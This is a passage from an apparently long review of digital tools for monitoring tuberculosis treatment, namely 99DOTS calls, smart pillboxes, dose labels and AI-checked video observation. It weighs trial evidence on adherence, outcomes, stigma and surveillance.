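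The calls correctly showed whether patients were taking their medicine for 69% of these patients. A health worker who assumed that everyone was taking it would have been right about 88%, but would have found no lapses. Patients with no recent call were nearly twice as likely to be off the drug as patients overall (22% against 12%). That is some help to a busy clinic, though less than one would hope for from a daily record.

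The results might be worse in the wider patient population. Thomas and colleagues could not enrol or find 22% of eligible patients, who were probably less involved with their clinics. Patients also pass the urine test if they took a dose in the last two days, even if they skip every other day.

A smaller Tanzanian study in the review found much the same pattern. Of the 52 patients without a recent call, 41 were taking their medicine, and 7 of the 18 patients who weren't taking it had called. In a study in the Philippines, only two of 103 patients were not taking the drug, and both had called. Zary and colleagues rate the certainty of all this evidence as very low, because the studies were prone to bias and their results varied widely. Even so, the findings are much less encouraging than those from the early pilots with just over 40 patients. In *99DOTS*, an earlier description of the system,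 Cross and Thies reported that patients in those pilots had recorded over 90% of doses correctly.

### When health workers fill in the gaps

Health workers can change a red day later. They are supposed to contact a patient who hasn't called, and if the patient reports having taken the pills, the worker can enter a manual dose, meaning one that a health worker enters because the patient or device did not report it.

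In the Indian study, counting manual doses halved the false alarms, from 157 to 79. But it also reduced the number of people correctly recorded as missing doses from 44 to 28, out of 72 who were off the drug. The record showed the other 44 as taking it.

In their entries, the health workers cleared 94 of the 201 people, and 16 of those 94 were not taking their medicine. If they had picked 94 names at random, they would have cleared about 21 such people. Contacting patients was therefore only slightly better than chance at identifying who was taking their pills, and the difference is small enough that it could be luck.

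Thomas and colleagues suggest that patients were reluctant to admit lapses when a health worker called. That would fit the pattern. Someone who stops taking pills and stops calling has, in a way, reported the lapse honestly, but then a health worker calls and asks a question with an obviously preferred answer. Zary and colleagues add that health workers may also want to report good results. The urine tests can't show how much of the error came from patients and how much from health workers.

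Patients' answers seemed to depend on how the question was put. *Measuring Tuberculosis Medication Adherence* (Subbaraman, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) compared the urine results with what patients said about their pills during the same home visits. Only 23% of the people who were off the drug admitted missing a dose when asked about the previous four days, but 52% admitted a lapse when asked when they had last missed one, at any time in treatment. Subbaraman and colleagues think people may find it easier to admit an old lapse than a recent one, and an old lapse turned out to be a sign of a current one.

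This one question was about as accurate overall as the patients' daily calls. It caught 52% of the people who were off the drug, against 70% for the calls (using a stricter cut-off than in the table), but it raised fewer false alarms. Once manual doses were included, the 99DOTS record caught only 33%. However, researchers asked the question, and patients might answer their own clinic's staff differently.

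*Implementation, feasibility, and acceptability of 99DOTS-based supervision of treatment for drug-susceptible TB* (Kiwanuka, Kityamuwesi and colleagues, 2023) followed 462 patients at 18 health facilities in Uganda. The median patient reported 58.4% of doses by phone. Including the doses that health workers entered manually raised the median to 99.4%.

Kiwanuka and colleagues treat the higher figure as confirmed adherence. It may be roughly right, since many of the Indian patients who didn't call were taking their pills. But nobody tested the Ugandan patients' urine, and health workers' entries relied largely on what patients told them. By a rough calculation, health workers entered about 30,000 doses but logged only 1,356 extra phone calls, home visits and clinic visits. They must often have entered days or weeks of doses at once, perhaps when the patient came to collect more pills, in which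 case the daily record is partly based on occasional conversations.

The two medians also lead to different decisions, though neither identifies which patients need a visit. A clinic will think half its patients are in trouble if it believes the 58.4%, but hardly any if it believes the 99.4%.

### Calls without pills, and pills without calls

Of the patients in the Indian study, only the 28 who called while off the drug could have been trying to deceive the monitor. The 157 false alarms came from patients who took the medicine but didn't call. Most of the people who had stopped taking their pills had also stopped calling, whereas someone determined to cheat would have kept calling.

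Even some of the 28 may have been innocent. Thomas, Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 62 patients and 31 health workers in the same three cities for *Explaining Differences in the Acceptability of 99DOTS*. One woman left the envelope at home with her son, took the loose tablets to work, and asked him at night whether he had made the call. Another patient's daughter waited until the pack was empty and then called every number on it in one go. A man saved the first number in his phone and called it every day until someone corrected him. None of them was trying to deceive the clinic, but calls like these are weak evidence of whether a patient took a pill on a given day.

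Some health workers suspected that some patients were calling without taking their tablets. A counsellor thought patients "may dial the phone number for our sake and throw out the tablets". Rewarding patients for calling, to reduce the number of red days, would probably lead more of them to do this.

Patients' reasons for not calling were mostly mundane. Many shared a phone with a relative who took it to work. Others lost their SIM card, had no signal at home or couldn't read the small print on the envelope. One man couldn't charge a phone at home because his hut had no electricity. A clinic that treats these missing calls as missed doses will wrongly conclude that patients are skipping their medicine when poverty kept them from calling.

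Other patients got bored, including a 19-year-old who said he was "tired of calling daily". The figures also show this fatigue. Indian patients in the later months of treatment were somewhat less likely to have called recently than those in the first two (64% against 71%), but about as many were taking their medicine (87% against 90%). In Uganda, the median share of doses reported by phone fell from 71% in the first month to 46% in the sixth. A health worker checking the calendar would think patients were missing doses when many had only stopped calling.

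Stigma caused a more serious problem. Some patients hid nothing from the clinic but had not told their families that they had tuberculosis or HIV, and they took their pills in the dark or outside the house. Making a phone call with each dose made the illness harder to hide. So did the envelope, because patients could no longer cut the blister pack into small strips that would fit in a pocket. A 51-year-old man made his calls out of his children's sight.

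Ugandan researchers redesigned the envelope to look like a booklet, partly for this reason. Even so, about 30% of the 83 patients they surveyed were uncomfortable using 99DOTS in front of others or worried that it would give away their illness.

### Closer to the clinic, or further away

Some of the Indian patients felt looked after. A 50-year-old woman said, "It feels good that the government is calling me". A 19-year-old woman felt that her health visitor "still remembers me", because whenever the patient failed to call, the visitor explained the dangers of stopping treatment. Several patients described repeated calls or home visits. None of the patients who praised this regular contact had taken supervised doses at a clinic under the old system, so they were probably comparing 99DOTS with the usual treatment for other illnesses, where hardly anyone checks on patients.

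Others missed seeing a health worker. A 32-year-old man had only one visit. He told staff that he felt isolated, but "nobody is interested in my worries". A woman whose leg went numb during treatment could discuss it with the doctor only once a month, and thought that more frequent visits might have got her some advice. A health visitor in Mumbai was pleased to be meeting patients monthly instead of watching their doses, and said "I can relax and focus on my work", but patients had valued some of the time that 99DOTS saved.

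Staff generally liked the system, and not only because it saved time. One official described a patient who had stopped calling and, when someone contacted her, turned out to have side effects, which is the kind of problem the system is meant to catch. Staff at the HIV clinics were less happy because they had taken over tuberculosis treatment at the same time without extra colleagues.

Contact could also do harm. Two women, aged 65 and 50, said that staff had scolded them for not calling. The younger woman was fasting for Ramadan and had no time to call in the early morning. Patients who said they took their pills regularly resented the scolding, understandably, since the calendar was often wrong. The home visit is the most supportive step in the scheme on paper, but a man with HIV said that health workers who came to his home had told others he had tuberculosis. After people learned that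 he also had AIDS, he felt "unworthy to live".

Patients noticed when nobody acted on the data. A 28-year-old man was told to expect a home visit, but "they never came". Patients who could see that staff used their calls felt more motivated to keep making them. For the others, calling was a daily effort with no visible purpose, and some had never been told why they should do it. "What is the reason for calling?" a 29-year-old man wondered. Another patient thought the reminder texts came from his son's employer.

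Uganda had a similar gap in follow-up. Health workers logged a supportive call or visit for 261 (64%) of the 409 patients who went more than three days in a row without calling. Yet all 83 patients in the Ugandan survey said that 99DOTS made them feel more connected to their health worker. Kiwanuka and colleagues attribute this partly to the redesign, in which callers heard recorded messages of thanks and encouragement from local health workers. Ordinary care was also easy to improve on, because most of these facilities did not follow up patients who missed an appointment to collect their pills. But the researchers ran the survey by phone, among people enrolled in a phone-based scheme, and asked them to agree or disagree with set statements, which gave unhappy patients less opportunity to explain themselves than the Indian interviews did.

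### Whether more patients finished treatment

*Digital adherence technology for tuberculosis treatment supervision* (Cattamanchi, Crowder and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of whether 99DOTS improved results at the same 18 Ugandan facilities. The trial was stepped-wedge, a cluster-randomised design in which every facility starts with ordinary care and switches to the new method at a randomly assigned time. Three facilities switched each month. Ordinary care was nominally DOT, usually with an untrained relative as the observer.

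Treatment succeeded for 72.7% of the 891 patients who started after their facility had switched, and for 70.9% of the 1,022 who started before. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.58), where 1 means no difference. The interval includes both a worthwhile benefit and a real harm.

Only 52% of the patients in the 99DOTS period were enrolled in 99DOTS within their first month. Most of the rest had no regular access to a phone. Treatment succeeded for 86.6% of those who did enrol. For everyone else in the same period, the success rate works out at about 58%, well below the 70.9% under ordinary care. Most of these other patients never used 99DOTS, so it is unlikely to have made them worse. More probably, as Cattamanchi and colleagues warn, the patients who enrolled were already the most likely to finish treatment. Some of the others had died or disappeared before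 anyone could enrol them.

One result of the trial favours 99DOTS: overall treatment results were about the same as before when patients could take their pills at home, at a time they chose. That alone may be worth having for someone who would otherwise have to travel to a clinic. But the result doesn't show that the daily record helped, and some of the planned follow-up, including task lists for health workers, was never fully in place.

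In a study in the Indian state of Karnataka, patients at HIV clinics that used 99DOTS were 1.3 times as likely to die, drop out of treatment or have it fail as patients at clinics without it. But the clinics using 99DOTS had also switched to daily pills and started providing tuberculosis care, so 99DOTS may not have caused the difference.

A newer Indian trial should give a clearer answer. *A trial comparing digital tools to help tuberculosis patients complete their treatment* (2026), an entry in the ISRCTN trial registry, describes 1,081 patients randomly assigned to call a free number every day, use an electronic pillbox, or call only when they refilled their prescription, usually once a month. All three groups get a phone call if an expected signal is three days late and a home visit if it is seven days late, so the trial tests what daily reporting adds when the follow-up is otherwise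 the same. Up to three random urine tests per patient will check whether they took the drug. Patients in the daily-call group have a single number printed on their medicine container, so the designers have dropped hidden numbers. The completion date was 19 October 2026, and the registry lists no results.

The Indian School of Business, which runs the trial, also plans to use machine learning to recommend how clinics should use their health workers' limited time. Urine results would be a safer input for that software than a calendar full of manual doses.

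## Smart pillboxes and dose labels in large trials

Barely half of the patients in the Ugandan trial of 99DOTS ever used it, so the trial could not show whether a daily record improves treatment. The Adherence Support Coalition to End TB (ASCENT) ran larger trials in Ethiopia, the Philippines, South Africa, Tanzania and Ukraine. Each trial compared health facilities or districts that offered digital tools with others that continued their usual care.

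The trials used two tools, an electronic pillbox and a label on the pill packet. The label, similar to 99DOTS, had a code that the patient texted to a free number after taking the day's dose. In Ethiopia the same code worked for a whole week, so a patient could text it without touching the pills. Patients without a phone got a pillbox instead. Health workers saw the signals from both tools on the same online calendar.

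### When help is also a threat

In Ethiopia, patients who missed doses first got phone calls, then home visits. Those who missed more than fourteen doses in a row, or had repeated shorter gaps, went back to directly observed therapy (DOT). That last step turns a support tool into a threat of closer supervision, so anyone who knows the rule has a reason to keep opening the box, whether or not they take the pills.

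Other trials ended the sequence differently. The last step in the South African protocol *Evaluation of adherence monitoring system using evriMED with a differentiated response* is motivational counselling. None of these trials compared counselling with DOT as the last step, so they don't show whether the threat of DOT keeps people on treatment or leads them to open the box without taking the pills.

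Patients can also feel threatened by home visits. Leung, Alacapa and colleagues interviewed patients in the Philippines for *Digital Adherence Technologies and Differentiated Care for Tuberculosis Treatment and Their Acceptability* and concluded that the patients kept up their treatment partly to avoid visits that might reveal their illness to the neighbours. A 26-year-old woman interviewed for *Acceptability of Digital Adherence Technologies to support people with drug-susceptible TB* said everyone on her street knew what it meant "when the van from the clinic stops at your gate".

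Madden, Tadesse and colleagues (2025), in *Process Evaluation of Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Trials of Digital Adherence Technologies for Tuberculosis*, examined how staff ran all five trials. They heard that some patients gave false addresses to avoid visits. Some health workers believed that patients were opening the box without taking the pills, to stop the phone calls. Nobody tested these patients' urine, so the suspicion may have been wrong, but it still damaged the health workers' relationship with them.

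### Results in five countries

*Effect of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes* (Jerene, van Kalmthout and colleagues, *The Lancet*, March 2025) reports the results from four of the countries. The trials enrolled 25,606 people in 220 clusters. A poor outcome meant that treatment failed, or that the patient died, lost contact with the clinic, or had to switch to drugs for resistant tuberculosis. The odds ratios below for those four countries come from a press release by KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation, which led the research, titled *Researchers Unveil Ground-breaking Insights on Digital Technologies in Tuberculosis Care* (2025). An odds ratio above 1 means more poor outcomes with the digital tools.

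| Country and tool | Odds ratio for a poor outcome (95% interval) |
|---|---:|
| Philippines, pillbox or label | 1.13 (0.72 to 1.78) |
| Tanzania, pillbox or label | 1.49 (0.99 to 2.23) |
| South Africa, pillbox or label | 1.19 (0.88 to 1.60) |
| Ukraine, pillbox | 1.15 (0.83 to 1.59) |
| Ethiopia, pillbox | 1.04 (0.74 to 1.45) |
| Ethiopia, label | 1.14 (0.83 to 1.61) |

Every interval includes 1, so no single trial shows a difference. But every estimate is above 1, the direction of worse outcomes with digital tools, and the first four trials had nearly the same design. A rough calculation that weights those four by their precision gives a combined odds ratio of 1.22, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.46, which would mean slightly worse outcomes with the tools. Adding the trial in Ethiopia brings the estimate a little closer to 1. These results make it hard to argue that the trials were too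 small to detect a worthwhile benefit. They don't prove harm, because the calculation ignores the details of each trial and about one patient in seven had no defined outcome.

A better argument for the tools is that many patients at the sites assigned to digital tools never got one. In these four countries, the share of patients at those sites who started using one ranged from 55% (Ukraine) to 74% (South Africa). Comparing whole sites would dilute any benefit to the patients who used the tools.

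That explanation doesn't fit the Ethiopian trial, where researchers enrolled patients individually and almost everyone assigned a tool used it. The researchers divided 3,858 people at 78 health facilities among pillboxes, labels and standard care. They followed them for twelve months and also counted recurrent tuberculosis. About 7.4% of the pillbox group had a poor outcome, compared with 7.7% of the label group and 7.3% of the standard care group. The researchers could not reach about a fifth of patients at twelve months, so they estimated those patients' outcomes statistically.

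One Ethiopian result did favour the labels. Clinics lost contact with 8 patients in the label group during treatment, compared with 21 in standard care and 13 in the pillbox group. The adjusted odds ratio for labels was 0.37 (0.15 to 0.95). This is weak evidence, because the numbers are small and two-thirds of the facilities lost nobody. It would also be odd if the labels kept people in treatment better than the pillbox, which has an alarm.

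### More pills taken, but no more cures

The ASCENT trials can't show whether the tools improved adherence, because patients in standard care had no device to record their doses. A Chinese trial solved this problem by giving every patient a pillbox that recorded when it was opened. Liu, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Digital adherence technologies to improve tuberculosis treatment outcomes in China*, randomised 24 counties or districts and analysed 2,686 patients. In half the areas, the box rang every day and doctors reviewed its record with the patient once a month. In the others, the box was silent and doctors could not see the record.

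Patients with the alarm and the monthly review missed 11% of their doses, against 27% in the comparison group, a reduction of 57% after adjustment. But 16% of patients in each group had a poor outcome or a recurrence within 18 months (risk ratio 1.01, 95% interval 0.73 to 1.40). The South African trial whose patients Mukora and colleagues interviewed also put a recording box in every home. The group with alarms and follow-up had better adherence but similar treatment outcomes.

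Taking many more pills made no difference to the disease, which seems strange because the pills cure it. Liu and colleagues suggest that patients in the comparison group may have taken enough of theirs. People with fewer recorded doses did have worse outcomes in both groups, but whatever made them miss doses, such as illness or moving away for work, could also have harmed them in other ways.

Part of the difference in adherence may also be measurement error. The box counted only openings of more than two seconds, and patients whose boxes rang made about 30% more "quick openings", perhaps to stop the noise. If some of them held the lid open a little longer without taking a pill, the record would overstate their adherence. A urine study in the research group's previous trial found that box openings were an accurate measure, but they may not have been equally accurate in both arms of this trial.

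Many poor outcomes also had causes that an alarm can't fix. In China, 62% of poor outcomes were patients lost during treatment, and the scheme barely changed that number. A reminder won't help someone who has left the district or can't bear the side effects. In Ethiopia, half of the poor outcomes were deaths, and a patient who starts treatment with advanced disease may die despite taking every pill.

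Even a perfect tool can improve outcomes only slightly where treatment already works for nearly everyone. The researchers in the Ethiopian trial expected 17% to 20% of patients in standard care to have poor outcomes, but only about 7% did. Even at the most favourable end of their interval estimate, the pillbox would reduce that share by 1.2 percentage points.

A trial in Tibet suggests that a monitoring package can improve treatment success when there is more room for improvement. *Effectiveness of a comprehensive package based on electronic medication monitors* (Wei, Hicks and Zhang, 2024) reports results for 278 patients randomly assigned to the package or to usual care with a silent box. Treatment succeeded for 94% of patients with the package and 73% of the others. Adherence was poor in 10% of months with the package and 37% without it, a gap similar to the one in China.

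But the trial in Tibet, which had the strongest result in favour of pillboxes, also gave patients the most human help. Besides the pillbox, they had an app for messages and video calls with health workers, free mobile data, and a supporter they had chosen themselves, often a relative, whom the researchers trained. The trial therefore can't show how much the monitoring contributed.

### What staff did with the signals

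In China, patients who missed doses often didn't get the extra human help they were supposed to receive. There, 196 patients missed enough doses to qualify for extra visits from local doctors. Staff reported giving most of them this intensive care, but the doctors visited them about 1.8 times a month, no more often than they had visited patients before (2.2 times). Patients with worse records were supposed to move to DOT, but only 53 of the 99 for whom there was information did.

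The ASCENT clinics had similar trouble. Madden and colleagues counted 11 home visits among 2,518 users of the tools in Ethiopia, 17 among 2,844 in the Philippines and 3 among 842 in Ukraine. Staff shortages limited visits in most countries, and the pandemic and the war in Ukraine made them harder. Only Tanzania, where community health workers already visited patients at home, recorded many visits (576 among 2,339 users). Staff at the average Philippine clinic opened the online record on 42% of weekdays, although they were supposed to check it daily.

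In the Philippines, staff were supposed to visit patients at home after two days without a signal. Alacapa, Tadesse and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement With Digital Adherence Technologies as Measures of Intervention Fidelity*, found that 32% of label users there had a gap of more than a week that staff had not dealt with promptly. These patients had the bother of reporting every dose, but there was little chance that anyone would notice if they stopped.

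The records also suggest that staff learned little when they did contact patients. Across the five countries, Alacapa and colleagues examined about 1.4 million days of treatment for 9,511 people. The devices reported a dose on 84% of those days. Health workers manually entered a dose on another 11% and confirmed a missed dose on only 0.3%. After contacting patients, staff recorded about 39 doses as taken for every one they recorded as missed.

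Many of those 39 were surely real, but nobody checked them, and urine tests of 99DOTS patients in India showed that manually recorded doses can hide missed ones.

Because follow-up was so patchy, the alarm probably explains most of the improvement in recorded adherence in China. Knowing that a doctor would look at the record each month may have helped too, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

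### What the wider evidence adds

*The impact of digital adherence technologies on treatment outcomes* (Mohamed, Zary and colleagues, 2025) combined a much larger body of research, with 76 studies and 86,586 participants. It covered text messages, apps, video and sensors as well as pillboxes and labels. In the 34 randomised comparisons of treatment success, the pooled odds ratio was 1.14 (0.99 to 1.30). An odds ratio above 1 favours the digital tools, so the estimate suggests a modest benefit.

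Mohamed and colleagues rate the certainty of that evidence as very low, and the studies' results were inconsistent. They also finished their search in March 2024, a year before *The Lancet* published the four-country results, which tend toward the opposite conclusion. Results also varied widely between tools, which the average does not show. Smartphone apps did better in three trials, while 99DOTS was not associated with any improvement.

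Less expectedly, patients using digital tools reported more adverse events (side effects and other medical problems during treatment). In six randomised trials, the odds ratio was 1.57 (1.25 to 1.97), and Mohamed and colleagues rate this evidence as moderately certain. A pillbox doesn't make a drug more toxic, but patients may have suffered more side effects because they took more pills. It is at least as likely that they had more chances to mention them.

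If that is right, this is some of the best evidence that monitoring can make patients more open, because a patient who reports nausea is volunteering information the device can't detect. Reporting side effects also matters for treatment, since they are a common reason to stop taking pills. However, three of the six trials tested video observation, so the finding may not apply to a box that only records when its lid is opened. The finding also concerns a fairly safe admission, since telling a nurse that the tablets make you sick is much easier than telling her that you threw them away.

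### Closer to whom?

Patients in the ASCENT trials mostly spoke well of the tools. *Feasibility and acceptability of the smart pillbox and medication label* (Tadesse, Mganga and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 379 users in Ethiopia, the Philippines, South Africa and Tanzania. Users rated how able and motivated they felt to use the tools, and how well the tools fitted their surroundings, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were all above 4.2. The share who felt more connected to their health workers ranged from 69% of label users in the Philippines to all 50 pillbox users in Ethiopia.

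Leung and colleagues' interviews with 25 Philippine patients help to explain why. One woman in her thirties was proud that someone at the clinic could see she had taken her medicine. A nurse said that patients who knew she was checking found it easier to approach her, though "it really depends on the person". Another nurse said that she and her patients had built trust, and that she did not supervise the reliable ones very closely. Her trust grew as she saw from the record that she could check less, much as Phumeza Tisile's nurses relaxed after watching her for a while.

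These answers come from the people most likely to be pleased, and neither study had a way to include patients who had come to hate the pillbox and stopped attending. Leung and colleagues invited two patients who had refused the tools, but both declined to be interviewed, as did some patients with poor adherence. Members of the project team conducted the interviews by phone, sometimes with the patient's treatment companion present, and the researchers had funding to introduce these tools in the Philippines. Everyone in the four-country survey was a current user, and a researcher questioned them at the clinic treating them.

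The South African interviews were better in this respect, since 12 of the 35 patients had poor adherence and three had given up their device. Even so, many described better relations with staff. A 56-year-old man returned his box because the alarm had started to drift by half an hour and he thought it would mislead him. A woman who no longer had hers admitted that she now took her pills at less regular times. In the published quotations, neither objected to being watched. But three people is a very small sample, and all three were still coming to the clinic.

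What patients were comparing the tools with also matters. Someone who used to pay a fare every day to swallow pills in front of a nurse may well feel warmer towards a nurse who phones now and then. That doesn't show they would prefer a pillbox that reports to the clinic over regular calls from a nurse who simply asks how they are.

### The box on the kitchen table

In the four-country survey, about one user in five felt uncomfortable using the pillbox or label in front of other people, and a similar share worried that it would reveal their tuberculosis. Some users in the Philippines and South Africa also worried about data privacy. But patients who no longer had to visit a tuberculosis clinic every day were less likely to be seen there, and several Philippine patients and nurses thought the tools kept a patient's diagnosis more private than DOT did.

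For *The effect of smart pillboxes on TB stigma among adults*, Jennings, Maraba and colleagues (2025) analysed questionnaires from 2,469 adults in the South African trial that gave everyone a box. Few patients reported being shunned, mocked or treated badly by health staff. The researchers found no evidence that the alarm and follow-up increased stigma.

The trial supports that conclusion only weakly. Both groups had a pillbox at home, so the trial could not detect any stigma caused by the box itself. The follow-up questionnaires covered only people who had been cured or had completed treatment, and the trial had little power to detect differences between the groups.

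In the raw figures at six months, 45 of the 907 patients with alarms and follow-up said tuberculosis made them feel unclean or dirty, compared with 11 of the 983 with silent boxes. Some of that gap existed at the start, when the counts were 37 and 23 in somewhat larger groups. Most clinics had no such cases, so a few clinics account for the whole difference, and something local may have caused it. Jennings and colleagues did not test this difference statistically. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that an alarm and home visits are harmless.

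### Is it still surveillance?

Vo and colleagues reported that activists argue these tools are another form of surveillance. That description is fair, because the pillbox sends a daily record of a patient's behaviour to an authority that may respond with a home visit. The best reply is that the tools reduce the burden on patients. KNCV Tuberculosis Foundation points out that outcomes were similar while the tools offered convenience and savings. A young man in the Philippines said a daily trip to the clinic would cost him 200 pesos in fares and leave him unable to work. If he is just as likely to be cured at home, he gains from staying there, even if the nurse can see when he opens a box or sends a text.

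The argument depends on outcomes being equal, and a trial that finds no difference does not prove they are. The Tanzanian interval includes more than double the odds of a poor outcome. The Ethiopian trial gives better support because its interval for the pillbox rules out an increase in poor outcomes of more than about three percentage points. Some patients would accept that risk to avoid daily observation, and a health ministry might too.

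The gain also depends on what the tool replaces. During the pandemic, Ethiopian clinics cut observation to once every week or two, then to once a month, so many patients in standard care were hardly under DOT. In the Chinese trial, 68% of the comparison group were treating themselves. For patients like these, a pillbox that reports to the clinic adds surveillance without saving them a daily journey. China's tuberculosis programme nevertheless planned to expand use of the monitors nationwide, in a version that reports in real time, largely because they improved recorded adherence.

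A pillbox that rings but reports to nobody might keep much of that improvement without the surveillance. None of these trials included one.

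## AI review of videos of people taking pills

In video-observed therapy (VOT), health workers watch patients take their doses on live or recorded video instead of in person. A video can show the patient putting the tablets in their mouth and swallowing, while a pillbox can only record that its lid has moved. Each patient may send well over a hundred videos, and some clinics now use software to check them.

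### When people watch the videos

*Smartphone-enabled video-observed versus directly observed treatment for tuberculosis* (Story, Aldridge and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial with 226 patients at 22 English clinics. More than half had a history of homelessness, prison, drug use, alcohol problems or mental illness. Half the patients filmed themselves taking every dose, seven days a week, on a free smartphone, and trained observers in London watched the clips. The others had directly observed treatment (DOT) three to five times a week, at home, at a clinic or at another place such as a pharmacy, and took the remaining doses on their own.

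In the first two months, 70% of the video group completed at least 80% of their scheduled observations, compared with 31% of the DOT group. Much of the gap came from patients who had less than a week of the observation they were assigned. About 90% of the video group had at least a week, but only 49% of the DOT group did. Among these patients, 77% of the video group and 63% of the DOT group reached the 80% threshold. The 77% includes clips corrupted by a software bug. Without them it falls to 67%, close to the DOT group's rate.

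The trial measured how often staff observed a dose, and patients may well have taken doses that nobody watched. Case managers reported agreeing to many of the missed DOT observations beforehand, because the patient had another commitment or they had chosen to trust the patient to take the dose alone. The groups did not differ significantly in treatment completion, loss to follow-up or hospital admissions, but the trial was too small to rule out differences.

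Burzynski, Mangan and colleagues (2022), in *In-Person vs Electronic Directly Observed Therapy for Tuberculosis Treatment Adherence*, compared video with an in-person service in New York that already worked well. They assigned 216 patients to use each method for 20 weekday doses, in random order. Patients could choose where to meet staff in person, and whether to use live or recorded video. Among the 173 who completed both periods, staff saw 89.8% of doses by video and 87.2% in person. Video seems to add little to the number of doses observed when meeting in person is already convenient.

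Patients still strongly preferred video. When they could choose how to continue, 146 of the 173 patients picked video, 10 picked in-person visits and 6 chose to take their pills unobserved. All 173 had volunteered for a trial of video, so other patients might be less keen.

Video takes less time than DOT for both patients and staff. In England, patients took less than two minutes to record a dose, or about 13 minutes a week, while those on DOT spent 29 minutes a week being observed. Staff spent about 3 minutes on each video dose, compared with 15 minutes for a dose at a clinic and 56 minutes for one in the community. Video cost an estimated £1,645 per patient over six months, compared with £5,700 for DOT five times a week.

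The gain in privacy is less certain. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive App That Improves Tuberculosis Treatment Management Through Video-Observed Therapy*, surveyed patients in Nanshan, a rich district of Shenzhen, China. About 43% of video patients felt that the scheme violated their privacy at least occasionally, compared with 35% of earlier patients on directly observed therapy (DOT), though the difference could be due to chance. Video patients send the clinic a daily recording of themselves instead of having to be seen there every day.

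### How the Shenzhen software works

In 2017 and 2018, 72% of patients in Nanshan's video scheme had at least 90% of their doses observed. By 2022 and 2023, only 16% of patients were uploading at least 90% of their videos. *An Artificial Intelligence Supervision Program to Improve Video-Observed Therapy for Managing Tuberculosis* (Guo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the low upload rate to patients' growing resistance to long-term storage of their recordings. The district's server held about 300,000 of them. The health workers who reviewed the videos had up to 15 public health tasks and typically took about a day to get to each video.

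In October 2023 the district added software that checks each video within seconds. Patients record themselves in an app that doesn't let them save a video to send later. They have to show the pills, put them all in their mouth and swallow.

One part of the software detects the pills in the video. Their colors make this easier, because patients on the standard treatment take red tablets for two months and then black-and-orange capsules. Another part uses 32 frames from the video to check whether the patient puts the medicine in their mouth and swallows it, based on both the images and the positions of points on the body, such as the elbows and wrists. The software marks the video "medication proved" only if it detects both the pills and the actions.

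If the software judges that a video proves the patient took the medicine, the system deletes the video and keeps only the verdict. If the software marks a video "medication unproved", it alerts a health worker, who must phone the patient, ask whether they took the medicine and record the answer. The worker can also watch the video, which the system deletes after the follow-up. Patients can see the verdicts in their app.

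When the software doesn't accept a video as proof of a dose, the patient may still have taken it. They may have forgotten to show the tablets before swallowing them, or the software may have overlooked a step they performed. The software can also accept a video from a patient who didn't take the dose. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some deception would escape it, and they judged its accuracy against specialists who watched the same videos, not against urine tests.

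### What 78% accuracy meant

The specialists reviewed 7,237 videos from 992 patients and found that 5,653 showed all three steps. The software agreed with the specialists on 84.7% of the videos, and the health workers agreed with the specialists on 78.1%.

The health workers' accuracy looks only slightly worse than the software's, but they had approved every video. Their accuracy of 78.1% is therefore just the proportion of videos that were valid (5,653 out of 7,237). If "positive" means a video that shows all three steps, the workers' sensitivity was 100%, because they approved every valid video, and their specificity was zero, because they rejected no faulty ones. The software's figures were 88.1% and 72.7%.

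The detailed results show which faults the software caught:

| What the specialists saw | Videos | Software accepted | Software sent for checking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three steps | 5,653 | 4,982 | 671 |
| Pills put in mouth and swallowed, but not shown first | 1,156 | 285 | 871 |
| Pills shown, but a later step missing | 302 | 135 | 167 |
| Pills not shown, and a later step missing | 126 | 13 | 113 |
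| Total | 7,237 | 5,415 | 1,822 |

The software accepted 4,982 of the 5,653 valid videos and sent the other 671, about one in eight, for checking. At that rate, a patient who makes a valid video every day would be wrongly flagged about once every eight days.

Guo and colleagues present the software's higher specificity as a greater ability to detect deception, but 1,156 of the 1,584 faulty videos lacked only the first step, showing the pills. In those videos, the specialists saw the patients put the medicine in their mouths and swallow it. The other 428 lacked a clear view of one or both of those actions, possibly because the phone was badly placed.

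The software was better at catching the less worrying fault. It flagged 75% of the videos in which the patient's only mistake was not showing the pills, and 65% of those that left out the patient putting the pills in their mouth or swallowing them. Of its 1,822 alerts, 671 were about valid videos and 871 were about pills the patient hadn't shown first. Only 280, or 15%, gave a stronger reason to doubt that the patient had taken the medicine.

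In routine use, the software flagged 5,285 (29%) of the 18,454 videos that 158 patients sent, an average of 33 alerts per patient. The share in the test was 25%, so patients don't seem to have learned to record videos that avoid alerts. But the comparison is rough, because the test left out videos with other people or moving objects in view.

It isn't clear that the software saved health workers any time overall, because Guo and colleagues did not measure the time spent following up on alerts. The workers used to spend about 17 seconds on a typical video, so watching all 18,454 would have taken them roughly 85 hours, or just under a minute for each of the 5,285 alerts. If the average phone call and its paperwork took longer than that, the software created more work than it saved.

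### Paying for the signal

Before the software arrived, patients who uploaded at least 70% of their videos over the treatment received about 90 yuan ($13) a month. Health workers also received extra pay when their patients had high adherence, which gave them a financial reason to approve videos. Their heavy workload may explain why they reviewed videos late and hurriedly, but the bonus may help explain why they never rejected one.

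Guo and colleagues worried that the payment encouraged some patients to upload videos in which they only pretended to take the medicine. The worry is reasonable, but the study doesn't show how many patients did this. Counting the faulty videos wouldn't give the number, because most of them show patients swallowing their medicine.

Recorded adherence can improve without the intended health benefit, as it did in a trial of payments for taking statins, which lower cholesterol. In *Effect of Patient Financial Incentives on Statin Adherence and Lipid Control*, patients who were paid had better recorded adherence, measured by how often they opened an electronic pill bottle, but their cholesterol did not improve compared with the control group's. Some may have opened the bottle without taking a tablet, or the extra tablets may have been too few to make a difference.

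A policy change ended Nanshan's payments to patients during the AI period. The share of patients who uploaded at least 70% of their videos barely changed, from 59% to 60%. Perhaps the money did not matter much by then, or perhaps quick verdicts and the deletion of videos made up for its loss. If deletion reassured patients, it wasn't enough to bring uploads back to their earlier level.

### Adherence, treatment and side effects

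Guo and colleagues judged the software's effect on care by comparing the 158 patients who used it between December 2023 and May 2025 with 149 who had used the older video scheme in 2022 and 2023. They did not assign patients at random, so other changes between the two periods, including the end of the payments, could have affected the results.

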